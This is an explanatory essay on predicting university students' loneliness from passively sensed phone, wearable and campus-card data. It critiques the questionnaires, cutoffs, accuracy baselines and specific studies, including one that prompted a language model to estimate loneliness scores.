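# Predicting loneliness from passively collected student data: validity, consent and harm

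## What loneliness is and how student data are turned into a prediction

Predicting loneliness from passively collected data means estimating whether a student is lonely from records of her everyday behaviour, such as when she unlocks her phone, where she carries it and which doors she opens with her campus card. Researchers call this data collection passive sensing because the student does not have to do or answer anything. Estimating a psychological state from behavioural data is called wellbeing inference. Computer scientists do much of this work, but they take their central measure, a questionnaire, from psychologists, who began to study loneliness systematically in the late 1970s.

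### Loneliness, isolation and solitude

Sensing researchers still cite Perlman and Peplau's definition of loneliness from *Loneliness Research* (1984), as the unpleasant experience of having relationships that fall significantly short in quality or quantity. What counts as short depends on what the person wants, so someone can become lonely without losing any friends if they come to want more from the ones they have. Social isolation, by contrast, is an objective lack of contact that an outsider could in principle measure. *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), a World Health Organization news release, makes the same distinction.

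Loneliness and being alone can each occur without the other. In *Loneliness and the College Student*, Peplau (1987) recalls being "painfully lonely" during her junior year in Paris, where she lodged with a couple close to divorce and attended lectures so large that she had little chance of seeing the same face twice. A location log of that year would have shown a shared home and rooms full of students. A participant quoted in the interview synthesis *Experiences of Loneliness Across the Lifespan* also described "how immensely lonely one can be in the midst of a friendship group".

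A student who eats, reads and runs by herself most of the week may like it that way, so her log can look bleak even though she is fine. According to *Changes of Solitude Behaviors among College Students*, students who choose solitude for reflection or creative work are typically less lonely and more satisfied with life, while others withdraw because of academic pressure or a lack of connections. Choice seems to matter a good deal. *Balance between solitude and socializing* used diary research and found that more time alone went with more loneliness on days when people had not really chosen it, and that the link was weaker on days when they had.

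*Researchers examine the relationship between loneliness and being alone* (Rajalakshmi, 2023) describes a University of Arizona study of more than 400 people who let their phones record 30 seconds of sound every 12 minutes. Time alone and loneliness overlapped by only 3%, which is a correlation of about 0.17 if "overlap" has its usual statistical meaning of shared variance. The overlap was about 25% among people older than 67, but Matthias Mehl, one of the senior psychologists on the study, said that in younger people the two are just different things. This is a problem for anyone trying to predict loneliness in students, since time alone is the sort of thing a phone can record.

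### Why anyone would try

The field began with a study at Dartmouth College. *StudentLife* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) used a sensing app to follow 48 students from one programming class through a ten-week term. It found that lonelier students moved about less, but it found no link between loneliness and the amount of conversation around them. Dartmouth (2014) announced the app with the line "your smartphone knows your state of mind -- even if you don't". This oversold the app, because the researchers determined how lonely students were from the students' own answers to a questionnaire.

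Wang and colleagues started from a sound observation, though, that a college doesn't learn of a student's troubles unless she goes to a dean or a teacher. The students who keep to themselves may be the ones who need help most. In *Eating Together, Eating Alone*, Chandler, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 255 students at a British university with the ULS-8, a short loneliness questionnaire scored from 8 to 32. Students who ate alone because they were apprehensive about reaching out to others scored 6.7 points higher than students who did not eat alone.

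Loneliness is also common among new students. *Experience of loneliness of incoming students* (Morgan and Gilani, 2026) reports on a questionnaire completed by 5,548 new undergraduates at fifteen English institutions. One question was "How often do you feel lonely?", and the possible answers were "hardly ever or never", "some of the time" and "often". Among UK undergraduates, 14.2% chose "often" and 36.3% chose "some of the time". Other recent figures differ widely. WHO gives 17 to 21% for people aged 13 to 29, while *Nearly half of young adults report loneliness in eight-country study* (Parker, 2026) gives nearly one in two for ages 18 to 24. These two figures come from different surveys of different populations, neither of them specifically students, and such percentages are hard to use without knowing what question was asked.

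Asking people repeatedly, the obvious alternative to sensing, wears them out. The Dartmouth app gave each student about eight short surveys a day. Students responded less as the term went on and complained about the longer surveys. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness*, give participant fatigue as a reason for using phone data. Asking rarely also causes problems. *Objective monitoring of loneliness levels using smart devices* notes that people find it hard to report accurately on a period as long as two weeks, and that their current mood affects their answers.

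The argument for acting early is that it could keep passing episodes of loneliness from becoming chronic, which can make depression more likely. This was Perlman and Peplau's aim, though they did not think anyone could or should abolish loneliness altogether. But most episodes do pass. Peplau cites a study by Carolyn Cutrona in which 75% of first-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles, were lonely at the start of the autumn term and only 25% were still lonely by spring, so two thirds of the lonely students had recovered. A perfect detector used in the first week would mostly have flagged students who would recover by spring. Predicting which students would stay lonely is probably harder than detecting who is lonely today.

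### Phones and campus records

The data are of two kinds. One is phone and wearable data, which come from volunteers who install an app and sometimes wear a wristband. *Loneliness and Social Isolation Detection Using Passive Sensing Techniques* (Qirtas, Zafeiridi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 29 studies, 18 of which used phones or wearables. Thirteen of those 18 used the accelerometer and GPS, ten used call and text logs, and seven used Bluetooth and the microphone. Each sensor serves as a proxy for something social or physical. GPS shows time at home and places visited, and Bluetooth detects other people's devices nearby, which researchers treat as a sign of company.

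Universities collect institutional data as a routine part of a student's attendance. She swipes a card to eat, her laptop joins the campus Wi-Fi, the library gate logs her entry, and the learning platform stores every login. She installs nothing and could hardly avoid leaving these records. StudentLife used a little institutional data. Dartmouth's network staff supplied a map of the wireless access points, which let the team work out which building a phone was in, and the registrar supplied grades. All the participants had signed a consent form, whereas a university that mines its own logs can cover everyone enrolled, including people who would never have volunteered.

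Campus records also contain little detail. A dining-hall swipe records only a place, a time and a price. Chandler and colleagues found that students who ate dinner alone scored 2.6 points higher on loneliness than those who did not, whereas eating breakfast alone made no significant difference. Among students eating alone at a university venue, those who felt embarrassed scored about four points higher than those who felt carefree, but a swipe does not record how a student feels.

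### One student's path through the pipeline

In *Identifying Behavioral Phenotypes of Loneliness and Social Isolation with Passive Sensing*, Doryab, Villalba and colleagues (2019) tracked 160 first-year students at an American university for a sixteen-week semester. Suppose a fictional first-year student, Ruth, joins a similar project. The methods described are from that study unless another team is named.

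Ruth installs AWARE, an open-source sensing app, and puts on a Fitbit. Every ten minutes, the phone records her location and the Bluetooth devices around her. It also logs her calls, texts and unlocks, while the Fitbit tracks her steps and sleep. Using these raw records assumes that Ruth takes her phone everywhere and keeps it charged, which students may not always do. Wu and colleagues started with 151 participants but could use data from only 88, because some dropped out and others had less than the required seven days of data out of fourteen. If lonely students are more likely to drop out, a study that analyses only the remaining students will underrepresent them.

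Software then converts the records into features, which are numbers such as minutes of screen time on one day. Doryab and colleagues divided the semester into 45 kinds of time segment, such as weekday evenings and weekend mornings, and computed 77,805 features. This approach assumes that a number means the same thing for everyone, but one student may spend Friday evenings off campus because she waits tables and another because she goes to parties. Studies in the review by Qirtas and colleagues give reason to question the assumption. One links loneliness in young people to less phone use at certain hours, while another finds that students at risk of loneliness spend more time on their phones each day. Also, with nearly 500 features for every student, some will correlate with loneliness by chance.

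At the end of the semester Ruth fills in the UCLA Loneliness Scale, the standard questionnaire, and scores 43 on its range of 20 to 80. Doryab and colleagues split the scale at 40, so Ruth's label, the value the model has to predict, is "high". This label assumes that her answers capture her loneliness and that a 43 belongs with a 70 rather than a 39. Nepal, Wang and colleagues (2021), who surveyed the practice across mental health sensing, explain that splitting a score into classes makes the prediction problem simpler. They add that when a scale has no recommended cutoff, researchers usually split at the mean or median. With a median split, "high" means only that a student scored as lonelier than half the sample.

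The next step is to train a model on the features and labels of many students. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as it can. Anyone who uses the model on new people assumes that the features associated with loneliness among these volunteers, in this semester, are also associated with it in other groups and at other times.

In her second year Ruth leaves the app running but fills in no questionnaire, and the model outputs "high". This means only that her records resemble those of students who scored above 40. Anyone who reads it as "Ruth is lonely" is accepting every earlier assumption and also assuming that her habits still mean what they meant a year ago.

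In the last step, an app or a person acts on the prediction, for example when an app suggests a club to Ruth or an adviser calls her. This assumes that the contact does more good than harm and that Ruth is willing to be contacted. This step has been researched the least. Nepal and colleagues note that far more studies detect mental states than try to intervene. One early app they describe, BeWell, changed the phone's wallpaper to inform users about their sleep, activity and social interaction.

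### Reading the results

Accuracy is the share of students whom the model labels correctly, and it means little unless compared with a baseline, the accuracy of some trivial rule. At the end of the semester, 94 of the 160 students in the Doryab study scored above 40. Labelling every student "high" would have been right 58.8% of the time, so the 80.2% accuracy of the study's model should be compared with 58.8%, not with the 50% of a coin toss. Accuracy is even less informative when the condition is rarer. If 14.2% of students are often lonely, a rule that labels no one as often lonely is 85.8% accurate but identifies none of those students.

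Recall, the share of lonely students whom the model identifies, is zero for that rule, which shows its failure. But recall can be just as misleading, since calling every student lonely gives a recall of 100%.

Some models predict the loneliness score itself. Researchers usually judge them by the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predicted and actual scores in points on the scale. Wu and colleagues report an error of 3.29 points at midterm on the ULS-8. This measure also needs a baseline, typically the error from predicting the average score for everyone. In Chandler's survey, the scores had a standard deviation of 4.9. If they were roughly bell-shaped, predicting the average for every student would give an error of about 3.9 points. Chandler surveyed different students in another country, so the comparison is rough, but an error of three or four points is not obviously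 small.

All such figures should come from students whose data were not used to train the algorithm, because it can memorise the data it was trained on. Cross-validation is the common way to do this with little data. Wu and colleagues trained on two thirds of the data, tested on the remaining third, and repeated this until each third had been used for testing. Doryab and colleagues left out one student at a time for testing. Either way, the held-out students come from the same study, so the procedure cannot show how well the model would do at another university.

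When Wang and colleagues found that less active students were lonelier, they were comparing students with each other. This does not show that Ruth gets lonelier in the weeks when she moves less. Comparing students and tracking one student over time can give opposite results. For example, students who use the library a lot might be less lonely than their classmates, while Ruth hides there whenever she feels left out. *Loneliness during COVID-19* reports both kinds of result, and in that case they agreed. People in worse health than others felt more socially lonely, and the same person also felt lonelier as their own health declined. An app meant to notice a change in Ruth needs evidence of how loneliness changes within one person, and collecting it requires repeatedly asking her how lonely she is, using the surveys that sensing was meant to replace.

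## What loneliness questionnaires measure and what they leave out

When a model outputs "high" for Ruth, it is estimating her questionnaire score, so any flaw in the questionnaire carries over into the prediction.

### The UCLA scale and its short forms

Doryab and colleagues used the revised UCLA scale, which has 20 questions that all begin "How often do you feel" and do not contain the word "lonely". Answers score from one point for "never" to four for "often". Eleven questions describe something unpleasant, such as feeling left out or having no one to turn to. The other nine describe something pleasant, such as feeling close to people, so researchers reverse their scoring and "never" earns four points.

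The ULS-8 keeps eight items, and the three-item version keeps only the questions about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated from others. Answers to these three questions ("hardly ever", "some of the time" or "often") are scored 1 to 3, so totals run from 3 to 9. Large surveys favour the three-item version because people can answer it quickly over the telephone, but short scales are less precise. Mund, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?*, gave several scales to 697 German speakers, nearly three quarters of them students. Reliability, the estimated share of variation in scores that is not random error, was 0.94 for the 20-item scale and 0.78 for the three-item version.

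One of the 20 questions is about feeling shy and another is about feeling "outgoing and friendly". Both describe personality at least as much as loneliness, since a shy student may be content with two close friends. The shyest answers to these two questions score eight points in total and the boldest score two, so temperament alone can move a student's total by six points, enough to raise it from 35 to 41. The ULS-8 has the same problem, because one of its eight items is "I am an outgoing person".

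*Revisiting the cognitive and behavioral aspects of loneliness* (2025) repeats a broader criticism by Marlies Maes and others that many items on the standard scales may capture things that accompany or predict loneliness, rather than the gap between the relationships people have and the ones they want. This may do little harm in a survey, because less extraverted people tend to be lonelier, but it matters more in passive sensing. A phone probably records how sociable a student is better than what she feels is missing, so a model could predict the UCLA label well partly by identifying introverts. Researchers could easily check this by dropping the two personality items, recomputing the labels and seeing whether the model still does as well.

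### Where "lonely" begins

The scale has no standard cutoff, so each team picks its own. Doryab and colleagues chose 40 because they reasoned that a student who answered "rarely" to all 20 questions would score 40 and so would rarely feel lonely. Taken literally, this is wrong, because "rarely" scores three points on each of the nine reversed questions. That student would score 11 × 2 + 9 × 3 = 49, well inside the "high" group. To score two points on every question, she would have to answer "rarely" to the unpleasant questions and "sometimes" to the pleasant ones. It would also be odd to describe everyone who scores 40 as rarely lonely, since a student could reach that score by giving the loneliest possible answer to six questions, the next loneliest to one and the least lonely to the remaining 13.

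Other researchers use different cutoffs. Doryab and colleagues cite categories from John Cacioppo's team, in which 44 and above is high, 33 to 39 is the middle and anything below 28 is low. Scores from 40 to 43 fall into none of these categories, so Ruth's 43 is "high" in one study and unclassified in another. The average score in the Doryab sample was just above 43. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, moving the cutoff from "above 40" to "44 or above" would change the label for about one student in nine.

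The gap between a 40 and a 41 is also much smaller than the scale's standard error of measurement. This is how far a person's score typically differs from her true score, the average she would get over many equivalent questionnaires. It equals the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability. The end-of-semester scores in the Doryab study had a standard deviation of 10.4. With the reliability of 0.94 from Mund's mostly student sample, the standard error is 10.4 × √0.06, or about 2.5 points. A student who scores 40 could plausibly have a true score from 35 to 45, a range of two standard errors either way.

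The difference between two students' scores includes the error in both, so its standard error is about 3.6 points. If one student scores 40 and another 41, the chance that the second is really lonelier is only about 61%. Their scores would have to differ by about seven points to rule out chance at the usual 95% level. *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales* cites lower reliabilities from earlier work, 0.89 to 0.91, which would raise the standard error for one student to between 3.1 and 3.4 points.

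Random error in the label also limits how accurate a model can appear. Suppose an app had every student's true score and applied the cutoff of 40. With bell-shaped scores and a reliability of 0.94, its labels would still disagree with the questionnaire's for about 8% of students, so it would appear about 92% accurate despite making no mistakes. Accuracy much above that on a label of this kind is reason to suspect luck or a flaw in the testing.

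The three-item version also has a cutoff problem. *Student Loneliness* (2025), a report from Ohio State University's Center for the Study of Student Life, counts a score of six or more as lonely, and 43.2% of students met that cutoff. A student can reach six by answering "some of the time" to all three questions. In the same survey, 88.7% agreed that their social relationships were supportive and rewarding. Even if every student who did not agree was lonely, nearly three quarters of the "lonely" students must have agreed. They may still have wanted more, which fits the definition of loneliness. But an adviser who receives a list of "lonely" students may assume they have nobody to talk to, which is not true of most of these students.

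*Single-item versus scale* (Chamberlain, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) used the same three questions in a Canadian survey and classed a score of four or five as "moderately lonely" and a six as "severely lonely". A student who answers "some of the time" to all three questions scores six, which counts as lonely in Ohio and severely lonely in the Canadian survey. A score of five does not count as lonely in Ohio.

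### Several kinds of loneliness in one score

Emotional loneliness is the lack of a close attachment, while social loneliness is the lack of a circle of friends or acquaintances. The 2022 review by Qirtas and colleagues contrasts a child who has lost their mother with one who has no playmates. One student might go out every evening with people she barely knows and miss the boyfriend she left at home. Another might live happily with her partner but wish she had a group to go out with. Their phones would record very different behavior, yet both could get the same UCLA total, and a model would have to learn to predict a high score from both patterns.

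Social and emotional loneliness often occur together. Mund and colleagues used another questionnaire, the Rasch-Type Loneliness Scale, which measures them separately, and found a correlation of 0.66 between the two parts. Correcting for random error in both parts raises this to about 0.79, so they overlap heavily but are not the same. The UCLA scale is harder to divide. Mund and colleagues cite analyses that sorted its items into one, two, three or five groups, and even researchers who agree on the number of groups disagree about which items belong in each.

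In *Unmasking Nuances Affecting Loneliness*, Qirtas, Zafeiridi and colleagues (2025) nevertheless divided a ten-item UCLA form into five social and five emotional items. They set the cutoff for each half at 10, using the same argument about answering "rarely" throughout. Of 205 American students, 24 were only socially lonely and 19 only emotionally lonely. Who falls into such small groups depends heavily on the cutoff, since one changed answer could move a student from "socially lonely" to "both" or to "not lonely".

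A single score also mixes passing and lasting loneliness. The UCLA questions don't specify a period, so each student decides whether "how often" refers to this week or this year. Mund and colleagues cite an analysis in which about half of the variation in answers to a single question was specific to the occasion, compared with about a quarter for a six-item scale. Some of that half is random error and some is real but temporary loneliness. *Beyond contextual stressors*, a study of prison officers that used the Italian UCLA scale, cites a correlation of 0.73 between scores from the same people on two occasions. That is well below the scale's reliability within one sitting, as one would expect if loneliness changes over time.

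Ruth's 43 could therefore reflect a bad month or her normal state, and an adviser could learn which only from another questionnaire later on. An early score does give some indication of later loneliness. At Ohio State, first-year students who were lonelier in the opening weeks tended to be lonelier in the middle of the semester too.

### Friends and loneliness

Phones and campus systems record contact between people, so it is useful to know how closely loneliness follows friendship. *Only the lonely*, a survey commissioned by the British higher-education news site Wonkhe, asked students about both. Of those who answered, 21.4% had a large group of friends at university, 61.9% had a small group, and 16.6% did not think they had any true friends there.

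| Friends at university | Lonely daily | Lonely weekly | Never lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 5.0% | 27.4% | 27.1% |
| Small group | 12.6% | 34.9% | 14.7% |
| No true friends | 41.3% | 31.1% | 10.5% |

Students without true friends were about eight times as likely to be lonely every day as students with a large group, but lacking true friends is still a poor way to identify lonely individuals. Combining the table with the size of each group shows that about 56% of the students who were lonely every day did have true friends. If a university knew exactly who had no true friends and flagged all of them, it would miss that 56%, and 59% of the students it flagged would not be lonely every day.

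A real system would probably do worse, because calling someone a "true friend" is a judgement about the quality of the friendship. Wonkhe could ask students for that judgement, but a Bluetooth log only records which devices were nearby.

### Asking directly

The UCLA scale avoids the word "lonely" so that people can describe the experience without admitting to the label. *Loneliness in Bereavement* notes that asking people outright is reasonable because they presumably know whether they feel lonely, but that a social norm may keep some of them from admitting it. According to Mund and colleagues, men report less loneliness than women when the question contains the word, but the difference disappears or even reverses when it does not. Men may be hiding their loneliness when asked directly, or the indirect questions may measure something slightly different that is more common among men.

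Chamberlain and colleagues compared a direct question about loneliness in the past week with a three-item scale in 43,235 Canadians with an average age of about 66. The question classed 24% as lonely and the scale 23%, but only about 58% of those identified by the question were also lonely on the scale. The two methods agreed on 81% of people overall, but because each classed most people as not lonely, chance alone would produce about 64% agreement. The researchers conclude that the measures give comparable overall classifications. That is fair for estimating how many people are lonely, but a system meant to identify lonely individuals needs the methods to agree on who they are.

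These were older people, and students may differ, but Mund and colleagues cite other studies in which single questions and longer scales identified different people as lonely. Morgan and Gilani asked new students one direct question about loneliness and three indirect ones. Among UK undergraduates, 14.2% said they "often" felt lonely, and between 10.4% and 12.3% chose "often" for each of the indirect questions. Any reluctance to use the word "lonely" doesn't show in these totals.

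The UK Office for National Statistics regards using a scale and a direct question together as the "gold standard", according to *Does unemployment lead to greater levels of loneliness?*. The Doryab and Qirtas teams each labelled students using only a UCLA scale. A direct question would have taken the students a few seconds to answer and shown how many of those labelled lonely would have called themselves lonely.

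### The same score in different countries

Researchers have translated the UCLA scale into many languages, and they usually test a translation by checking whether its items still correlate with one another. *Psychometric Evaluation of Three Versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale* tested the 20-, eight- and three-item versions with sexual-minority men in Taiwan. Each version fitted a single underlying dimension, as earlier researchers had found in Danish, Japanese and Hong Kong samples. By contrast, *Beyond contextual stressors* divided the items in its Italian data into isolation, relational connectedness and "trait loneliness". The trait loneliness items had an internal consistency of 0.52, below the common minimum of 0.7.

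Finding one dimension in every country is encouraging, but it does not show that a score of 41 reflects the same degree of loneliness in Taipei and Copenhagen. To show that, researchers have to test measurement invariance by checking whether equally lonely people from different groups give the same answers. They may not, because groups can differ in how they interpret a question or how willing they are to choose the most extreme answer.

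In Morgan and Gilani's figures for one campus, undergraduates from outside the UK were more likely than UK undergraduates to choose "some of the time" on all four questions, and less likely to choose "often". On the direct question, 14.2% of UK students and 11.3% of non-UK students chose "often", so the UK students appear lonelier if only that answer is counted. If "some of the time" is counted too, the non-UK students appear lonelier, at 56.1% against 50.5%. These percentages could mean that mild loneliness is more common among international students and severe loneliness rarer, or that international students avoid the end of the scale.

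Doryab and colleagues applied the same loneliness cutoff to everyone in a sample that was 57% Asian and 34% white. If groups within such a sample use the answer options differently, some students are mislabeled, and the model learns those errors.

### Is the student's answer the truth?

Computer scientists often call a model's labels the "ground truth". According to *Investigating the Reliability of Self-report Data in the Wild* (2021), research on emotion and mental states commonly uses people's own answers as the ground truth. Gao, Ananthan and colleagues (2023), in *Critiquing Self-report Practices for Human Mental and Wellbeing Computing at Ubicomp*, think this practice is the main reason predictions of wellbeing perform poorly. They point out that software recognises physical activities, which an observer can verify, with 83 to 100% accuracy. Nobody can verify a questionnaire answer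 by observation, and people may adjust their answers to look better.

Some researchers have therefore tried labels based on bodily measurements. Vedant Das Swain and colleagues (2022) compared such a label with self-reports, though for stress rather than loneliness. They used passive data from sensors and social media to predict both the stress people reported and how long they spent in high bodily arousal, which the researchers inferred from heart rate. According to Gao and colleagues' summary, psychological features were better at predicting reported stress, and behavioural features were better at predicting arousal. Das Swain's team called the mismatch between the two labels a "semantic gap". A developer who switches from one label to the other therefore changes what the model detects, even if the app still uses the word "stress".

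A label based on physiological data is not necessarily more accurate than one based on a questionnaire. Gao and colleagues criticize questionnaires, but they also doubt that arousal inferred from heart rate reliably measures wellbeing. A student's heart also beats faster when she is excited or has just climbed the stairs.

Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch among 781 students in the Netherlands in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*. The students wore a smartwatch for three months and answered up to 352 short surveys. The watch data matched the survey answers well for sleep and less well for tiredness. For most students, the two measures of stress had little or no relation. The project had excluded people with moderate to high depression, so this relation might differ among students in worse health. Siepe and colleagues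 warn against automatically blaming the surveys for such mismatches, because a broad concept like stress is both physical and psychological.

The case for self-report is stronger for loneliness than for stress. Loneliness is a feeling about how one's relationships compare with what one wants, and only the student has direct access to both. Other people can see some of it. In one study that Mund and colleagues cite, people with a partner rated their own loneliness on a nine-item UCLA form, and their partners, parents and friends rated it too. The self-ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with partners' ratings, 0.43 with parents' and 0.37 with friends'. This is good evidence that the scale measures something real. But a correlation of 0.37 means the friends' ratings shared only about 14% of their variation with the person's own, even though friends can hear what someone says about her life.

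If a student's own answer is the best available evidence of her loneliness, a model trained on such answers can at best predict what she would have said if asked. But random errors tend to cancel out over many students, so with enough data a model could in principle come closer to her usual answer than one questionnaire filled in on a bad day. Consistent errors remain, so if shy students score too high, or students who are ashamed of being lonely score too low, the model learns to score them that way too.

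Suppose Ruth tells an adviser that she is fine, but the model rates her loneliness as "high". The model has no separate access to what she feels. Its rating is based on how other students with similar data answered a questionnaire, and some of them may have been hiding something, as Ruth may be.

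## Studies that predicted loneliness in student volunteers

Several teams report predicting students' questionnaire answers with about 80% accuracy, and occasionally 90%, but they have worked with few people. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, passive-sensing studies have a median of about 60 participants, and only 2% check their model on outside data. Pulekar and Agu reached 90% with nine students and two weeks of phone logs. Doryab and colleagues considered that study too small and too thinly described to build on, so they followed 160 students for a full semester and reached 80.2%. In 2025, Wu and colleagues were still citing that result as an example of what phone and Fitbit data can do.

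### How the Doryab study reached 80.2%

The team had far more features than students. It dropped features with values missing for more than 30 students, and for each sensor it dropped students with too many gaps in their data. This left about 54,800 of the original 77,805 features, and 106 to 115 students for each sensor. Even if none of these features were related to loneliness, about 2,700 of them would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

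To pick out the useful features, the team first tried standard methods, including LASSO, which shrinks the weights of unhelpful features to zero. With LASSO, accuracy averaged 56.7%, slightly below the 56.9% that the team gives for always guessing "high". The team then adapted randomized logistic regression, which fits a simple model to many random subsets of the students and keeps the features that repeatedly prove useful. The researchers ran it separately on the features from each time segment, such as weekend evenings, and then once more on the features it had selected.

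Doryab and colleagues see the improvement over LASSO as a sign that their method is effective. It may be, since a good filter matters a lot with so many features. But they turned to it after the standard methods had failed on the same students, and they had no new group to test it on.

The selected features were also unstable. The team left out only one student at a time, so any two training groups were almost identical, yet none of the 3,055 step-count features was selected in every group. Bluetooth had the most features selected in every group, 278, but it was the only sensor that did worse than the baseline.

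For each sensor, the team trained two kinds of model and kept the more accurate one. It then combined the sensors' outputs, trying all 120 possible combinations of two or more of the seven sensor sets. It did all this twice, once with features from all the time segments, including single weeks, and once with averages over the whole semester.

| Data used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bluetooth only, all time segments | 55.6% |
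| All seven sensor sets, all time segments | 74.1% |
| Best combination, all time segments | 80.2% |
| All seven sensor sets, semester averages | 69.3% |
| Best combination, semester averages | 74.8% |

The 80.2% is therefore the accuracy of the best of 120 combinations, measured on the same students used to choose it. Cross-validation does not correct for choosing the combination after seeing the results. With about 100 students, sampling variation alone gives an accuracy near 74% a standard error of more than four points. Even if all 120 combinations were equally good, the highest-scoring one could easily come out six points ahead of the one that used everything. The 74.1% is a fairer estimate, although it also depends on the earlier choices. It would be better to choose the combination using some of the students and report its accuracy on others.

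### Who was left in the test

The paper's precision and recall are possible only if the model classified 81 students, correctly labelling 30 of the 39 with high loneliness and 35 of the 42 with low loneliness. The other 79 presumably had too much missing data for at least one of the six sensor sets in the best-performing combination.

In this smaller group "low" was the more common label, so the right baseline is 51.9%, not the 58.5% printed above the result, which makes the model's improvement over the baseline larger. Of the 94 students who scored "high" in the full sample, 55 were among the 79 missing from this group. That means 70% of the missing students scored "high", compared with 48% of those tested. If these counts are right, lonelier students were much more likely to drop out of the analysis, and a university using such a model would get no prediction for many of the students it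 most wanted to find.

### Patterns tied to single weeks

Doryab and colleagues also looked for patterns that a person could read, using Apriori, an algorithm that finds things that often occur together. One of the resulting rules describes students who spent little time off campus on weekend evenings, made only short visits on weekday evenings to the houses that host most social events, and seldom used their phones at certain hours. The rule has a "support" of 17%, which is roughly the share of students who fit it, and a "confidence" of 92%, the share of those students who were in the high-loneliness group.

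The 92% is less impressive than it sounds because the team had told the algorithm to discard every rule with a confidence below 90%. Any rule in the results therefore had to look accurate. The algorithm also searched only features that the prediction model had already picked for their link with loneliness, and the team did not test the rules on new students.

Another rule for high loneliness requires few sightings of a rarely met Bluetooth device on the weekend in the week of 8 March 2017, many such sightings on the weekend mornings in the week of 3 May, and particular screen habits in the weeks of 1 February, 15 March and 19 April. Because the rule depends on specific dates, nobody could apply it to next year's students. One would expect to find such a pattern by searching tens of thousands of features in about a hundred people, whether or not the features mean anything.

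### The 88.4% for change

The study's highest accuracy, 88.4%, was for predicting whether each student moved from "low" to "high" loneliness over the semester, moved from "high" to "low", or stayed in the same group. Doryab and colleagues write that only 13 of the 160 students changed group, seven downwards and six upwards. If so, predicting "no change" for everyone would be right for 147 students, or 92%, and would beat the model. But their table gives a baseline of 69.3%, which implies that nearly a third of the students changed group.

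The paper's counts are inconsistent. The high-loneliness group shrank from 102 students to 94, a fall of eight, but seven students moving down and six moving up would reduce it by only one. The precision figures for the 88.4% model fit a group of 112 students in which 33 changed groups, although only 13 students in the sample did. Under one Apriori rule, which covers 31% of the students, 92% of those covered became less lonely. That would be at least 45 people, compared with the seven counted as moving down.

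The larger number of changes is more believable. The scores of 58 students moved by at least seven points, and the average score was only about three points above the cutoff, so one would expect far more than 13 students to cross it. In that case the right baseline is about 70% and the model did beat it. It would have identified 11 of the 15 students who became lonelier and 10 of the 18 who became less lonely. (The table prints a recall of 75.8% for the second group, but its other figures fit 10 of 18, or 56%.)

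This was again the best of 120 combinations. The best combination for predicting the level of loneliness left out Bluetooth and used all the time segments, while the best one for predicting change included Bluetooth and used only semester averages. They may differ because change shows up in different data, but they would also differ like this if luck largely decided which combinations came out best.

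### Predicting the score itself

Wu and colleagues avoided the cutoff problem by predicting the total score. They followed students at the University of Melbourne for a 17-week semester and gave them the ULS-8 in weeks 7 and 17. They used phone data from the 14 days before each questionnaire. At 76 features a day, this gave 1,064 values for each of the 88 students with enough data.

They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Starting with all the features, they repeatedly measured the error and dropped the least useful feature until few were left. The average error was lowest with six features at midterm, at 3.29 points, and with eleven features at the end of the semester, at 3.98 points. They chose the number of features that gave the smallest error, then reported that same error as the model's performance. Because they picked the minimum from about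 a thousand steps, it will be somewhat too low even if the error at each step is unbiased. Their description also doesn't make clear whether they used data from the students held out for testing to rank the features.

The abstract gives these errors as "out of 32", but nobody can score below 8, so the scale spans only 24 points.

Wu's team does not report the error from guessing the average score for everyone. Chandler's British survey suggests an error of about 3.9 points, and the scores in the Doryab study, rescaled to a 24-point range, suggest 3.0 to 3.3. By either estimate, the end-of-semester model did no better than guessing the average. The midterm model did better only if the British figure is the more accurate guide. Both estimates are rough, but the team could easily have calculated the exact figure from its 88 scores.

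The selected features also give reason for doubt. At midterm they included the total time the phone was unlocked on days 3 and 8 and the shortest unlocked period on days 4 and 13. At the end of the semester they included the total unlocked time on day 5, the time of the first unlock after midnight on days 6 and 14, and the average delay between keystrokes on day 3. No day-specific feature appears in both lists, and it is hard to explain why loneliness would show in phone use on one day but not the next.

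Wu and colleagues argue that the core signals of loneliness may stay the same through the semester because the number of features was similar at midterm (six) and later (eleven). But two lists of similar length can have nothing in common. A better argument is that screen features made up five of the six at midterm and six of the eleven later. This is some evidence that phone use carries information about loneliness, though it doesn't show which kind of use does.

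### Asking a language model

The same team also tried a large language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is small and now several generations old. They described one sensor's data to it in words, told it it was an expert in human behaviour, and asked it to answer the eight questions as the student would, with a short reason for each.

When the model was given no examples, its error ranged from 7.4 points with battery or screen data to 11.1 points with keyboard data. Nearly all of the error came from overestimating loneliness. With keyboard data, the predicted scores were on average 10.9 points too high, so the model rated almost every student as much lonelier than they said they were. An app built this way would probably label students as lonely whatever they had been doing. Giving every student a 20, the midpoint of the scale, would almost certainly have been more accurate.

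The team then gave the model the same student's phone data from before the midterm questionnaire, along with her eight answers, as an example. The model had to predict her answers at the end of the semester from her later phone data. The errors fell to between 5.2 and 7.2 points. The abstract highlights the largest improvement, 42% for keyboard data, but even the smallest error is larger than the random forest's 3.98.

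The model now had the student's earlier answers, but the team did not check how well it would have done by simply repeating them. In the Doryab study, scores changed by an average of about six points over a semester, which corresponds to about 2.5 points on the ULS-8. The ULS-8 is a shorter, noisier scale, so the real figure could be somewhat higher, but copying the midterm score would probably still have been about twice as accurate as the language model. The phone data seem to have moved the model's estimate away from the midterm score, which was already a good estimate.

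Wu and colleagues also suggest that phones capture social loneliness better than emotional loneliness, because the model correctly predicted 41.27% of answers on a social item and 39.68% on an emotional one. These percentages match 26 and 25 correct answers out of 63, so the difference may be only one student.

### Beating the student's own average

*Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) found that about 77% of the studies it examined did not compare their model with simply guessing that each person feels the way they usually do. For some measures of mood, that guess explains over 80% of the variation in a population, yet it is useless for monitoring because it can't detect a change. The paper proposed judging a model by its "user lift", the improvement it makes over that guess.

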